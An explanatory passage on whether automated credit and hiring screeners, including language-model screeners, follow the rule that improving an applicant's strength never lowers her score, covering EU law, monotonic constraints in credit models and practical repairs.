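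The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

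The improving edit measures this kind of difference. If a company tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have improved her score, and a test shows that a higher income lowers it, the explanation misdescribes the principles the company applied to her, at least over that range of income. The test wouldn't show that she deserved the contract. She also couldn't insist on this form of explanation in every case, because the Court said only that it could be appropriate.

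The ruling also concerns fully automated decisions. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, explains that the Court treated the credit assessment as the decision because it determined what the phone company did. An employer whose recruiters decide for themselves after reading the screener's score could argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human makes the final choice. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

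The Act originally set the start date at 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of chapter III now apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so its date appears to have stayed at 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, which are in section 1 of chapter III. A company could argue that no system formally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

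If Article 86 applies, a wrong-way change could show that an explanation misdescribed the screener's role, for example by listing the analyst's grades as a point in her favour. It wouldn't show how a recruiter judged her file afterwards.

### Why credit models already follow this rule

Credit modellers required monotonicity before language models came into use, partly because lending records can be misleading. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, point out that people with more late payments don't always default more often in the data. Lenders may sell bad debts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment. People with a past default also struggle to get new credit, so few of them appear in the records. A model that simply fits the data could rate an obviously risky customer as safe.

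Chen and Ye think regulators would be unlikely to accept even a very accurate model that broke the rule. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, is more cautious. US supervisors expect models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and monotonicity is a standard way to meet that expectation. Tan adopts and defends the principle of requiring it for every input, but says this is "not a regulatory mandate".

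One way to enforce the rule is to punish violations during training. Chen and Ye's method minimises a sum of this form:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \max(0, -\text{slope})^2$$

The slope is the rate at which the output changes with a feature, counted as positive when the output moves in the right direction. Only negative slopes add to the sum, and each adds its square. If any violations remain after training, the method raises *λ* and trains again until they disappear.

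Another way is to build the rule into the model's structure. Many lenders use *gradient boosting*, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A tree might split applicants into those earning more than $60,000 and those earning less, then give each group a risk value. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that two popular gradient boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, enforce the rule by restricting which splits a tree can make and limiting the values it can assign. They would reject a split that gave the higher earners a higher risk, and the limits stop later splits from undoing that order.

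Even when each feature is constrained separately, a model can still reward a borrower for paying later. In their later study of late payments, Chen and Ye describe a borrower with one payment 60 to 89 days late and another more than 90 days late, who then misses a third. In a model with separate constraints, his risk score is 3.9 if the third payment is 30 to 59 days late, but only 3.4 if he waits another month. They needed an extra constraint on how the features compare with each other to remove this reward.

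#### What the constraint costs

Koklev used three boosting programs to train constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets. The main measure was *AUC*, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The losses below are averages over the three programs, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss of AUC |
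|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

A loss of 2.4% would take an AUC of 0.80 down to about 0.78. The largest loss for any one program was 2.9%, also on the Polish data. The constraints hurt the predicted probabilities there much more, raising their average squared error by 12.9%. The German test set was too small to distinguish the loss from zero.

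Koklev constrained only features whose direction of effect was clear from economic reasoning and earlier research. A tester choosing a strength to improve has to separate clear features from ambiguous ones in the same way.

Hiring data may contain prejudices that a constraint can block. Wang and Gupta invent an example in which a model learns from résumé scores affected by age discrimination and so gives lower scores to candidates with long experience. With a constraint, more experience can't lower a candidate's score. In their test on law students, adding two constraints to one type of model changed its accuracy from 94.89% to 94.97%.

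#### Can a model that breaks the rule give reasonable grounds?

Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that it can't. Their method explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with one whom the model would accept, then dividing the difference in risk among the features. A short credit history might account for 60% of the difference and recent credit inquiries for 31%. If the model treated a longer history as riskier over some range, the same method could list a good credit history as a reason for refusal. The bank could report this accurately, but the applicant couldn't sensibly act on it.

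In their example, a constrained neural network also predicted slightly better than an unconstrained one, with a test AUC of 0.797 against 0.787. They simulated the data to resemble credit card applications, so this is weaker evidence than Koklev's results.

The argument is convincing as an account of what makes a reason reasonable. Its standard is stricter than Regulation B's, because the regulation's commentary allows accurate reasons that make little sense to the applicant. A lender that accepts the argument has to fix the model, since a more honest notice would reveal the problem without fixing it.

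### Repairing a language-model screener

These constraints work on models with a fixed list of numerical inputs. A reference letter is text, not a number whose effect can be constrained, and an employer that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it. The practical repairs therefore change what the model is asked to do or how its verdicts are used.

#### Extract the facts and score them with a fixed rule

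The employer can have the language model fill in a form and let a simple program calculate the score. For the analyst's job, the rule might be:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{grade average} + 6 \times \text{years} + 4 \times \text{reference rating}$$

With a 3.4 average, four years of experience and a reference rated 4 out of 5, she gets 34 + 24 + 16 = 74. A 3.7 average will always bring her to 77, as long as the model copies the number correctly. The program can also print the reasons directly from the sum, which avoids the kind of mistake Phi-2 made when it reversed the direction of factors it had to explain. If the employer doesn't want to reward experience beyond six years, it can cap that term, and improving a strength will still never lower the score.

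Tan's analysis of credit systems shows where this can fail. A chain of steps is sure to be monotone if every step is, but the first step here is still a language model, which may not be. If the model gives a warmer reference a 3 instead of a 4, the analyst's score drops to 70. This fault is at least easy to find, because the form shows which entry changed. Extraction can also miss things. MiniMax-M3's checklists, for example, overlooked most of the missing requirements. The employer should check how the improving edits affect the form entries as well as the final score.

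The main loss is flexibility. Suppose an applicant spent five years as a research nurse and ran all the statistics for her hospital's trials. She might score zero on a form with a box for "years as a data analyst", but a model that read her whole file could recognise the experience. The same problem affects people with foreign grades, career breaks or unpaid work.

The employer could let the model award extra points for unusual merits, but the model might award fewer when the grade rises, which would bring back the wrong-way change. Hiding the grade while the model awards these points would prevent this, but the model then couldn't take into account that the grade came from an exceptionally hard course.

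#### Test before release

An employer that wants to keep the flexibility of the model's judgement can run the test on a large sample of applications before using the screener, and again after every change to the model or prompt. But passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the screener will treat every application correctly. Even if the test finds no failures among 200 applicants, the failure rate could still be 1.5%.

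The right response to a failure is also unclear. The employer can add an instruction such as "never lower a score because of a good grade", but the model may then penalize a different strength. Tan warns that even training penalties can leave violations that depend on the input and are hard to audit. An instruction in a prompt is probably a weaker remedy. The employer should test any new prompt on applications it didn't use when writing the prompt.

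#### Send affected cases to a person

An employer or lender can keep using the screener unchanged if a recruiter or loan officer takes over whenever the improved copy of an application does worse than the original. Finding those cases is expensive because each application must be run many times. For 1,000 applicants, testing one strength each with five runs of both versions takes 10,000 queries instead of 1,000, not counting controls. The test will still miss faults in how the screener treats other strengths.

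A person can read an unusual application sensibly, but people make some of the same mistakes, such as doubting the commitment of overqualified men. The reviewer should judge the file before seeing the screener's score, since the score could influence their judgement. Review also takes time and makes decisions less uniform, since two loan officers may disagree about the same borrower.

Adding a human reviewer can also change which reasons the lender must legally give for a refusal. Under the commentary to Regulation B, if an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score neither approves nor rejects the application and the officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender therefore has to record what the officer considered and can't send the screener's rationale instead.
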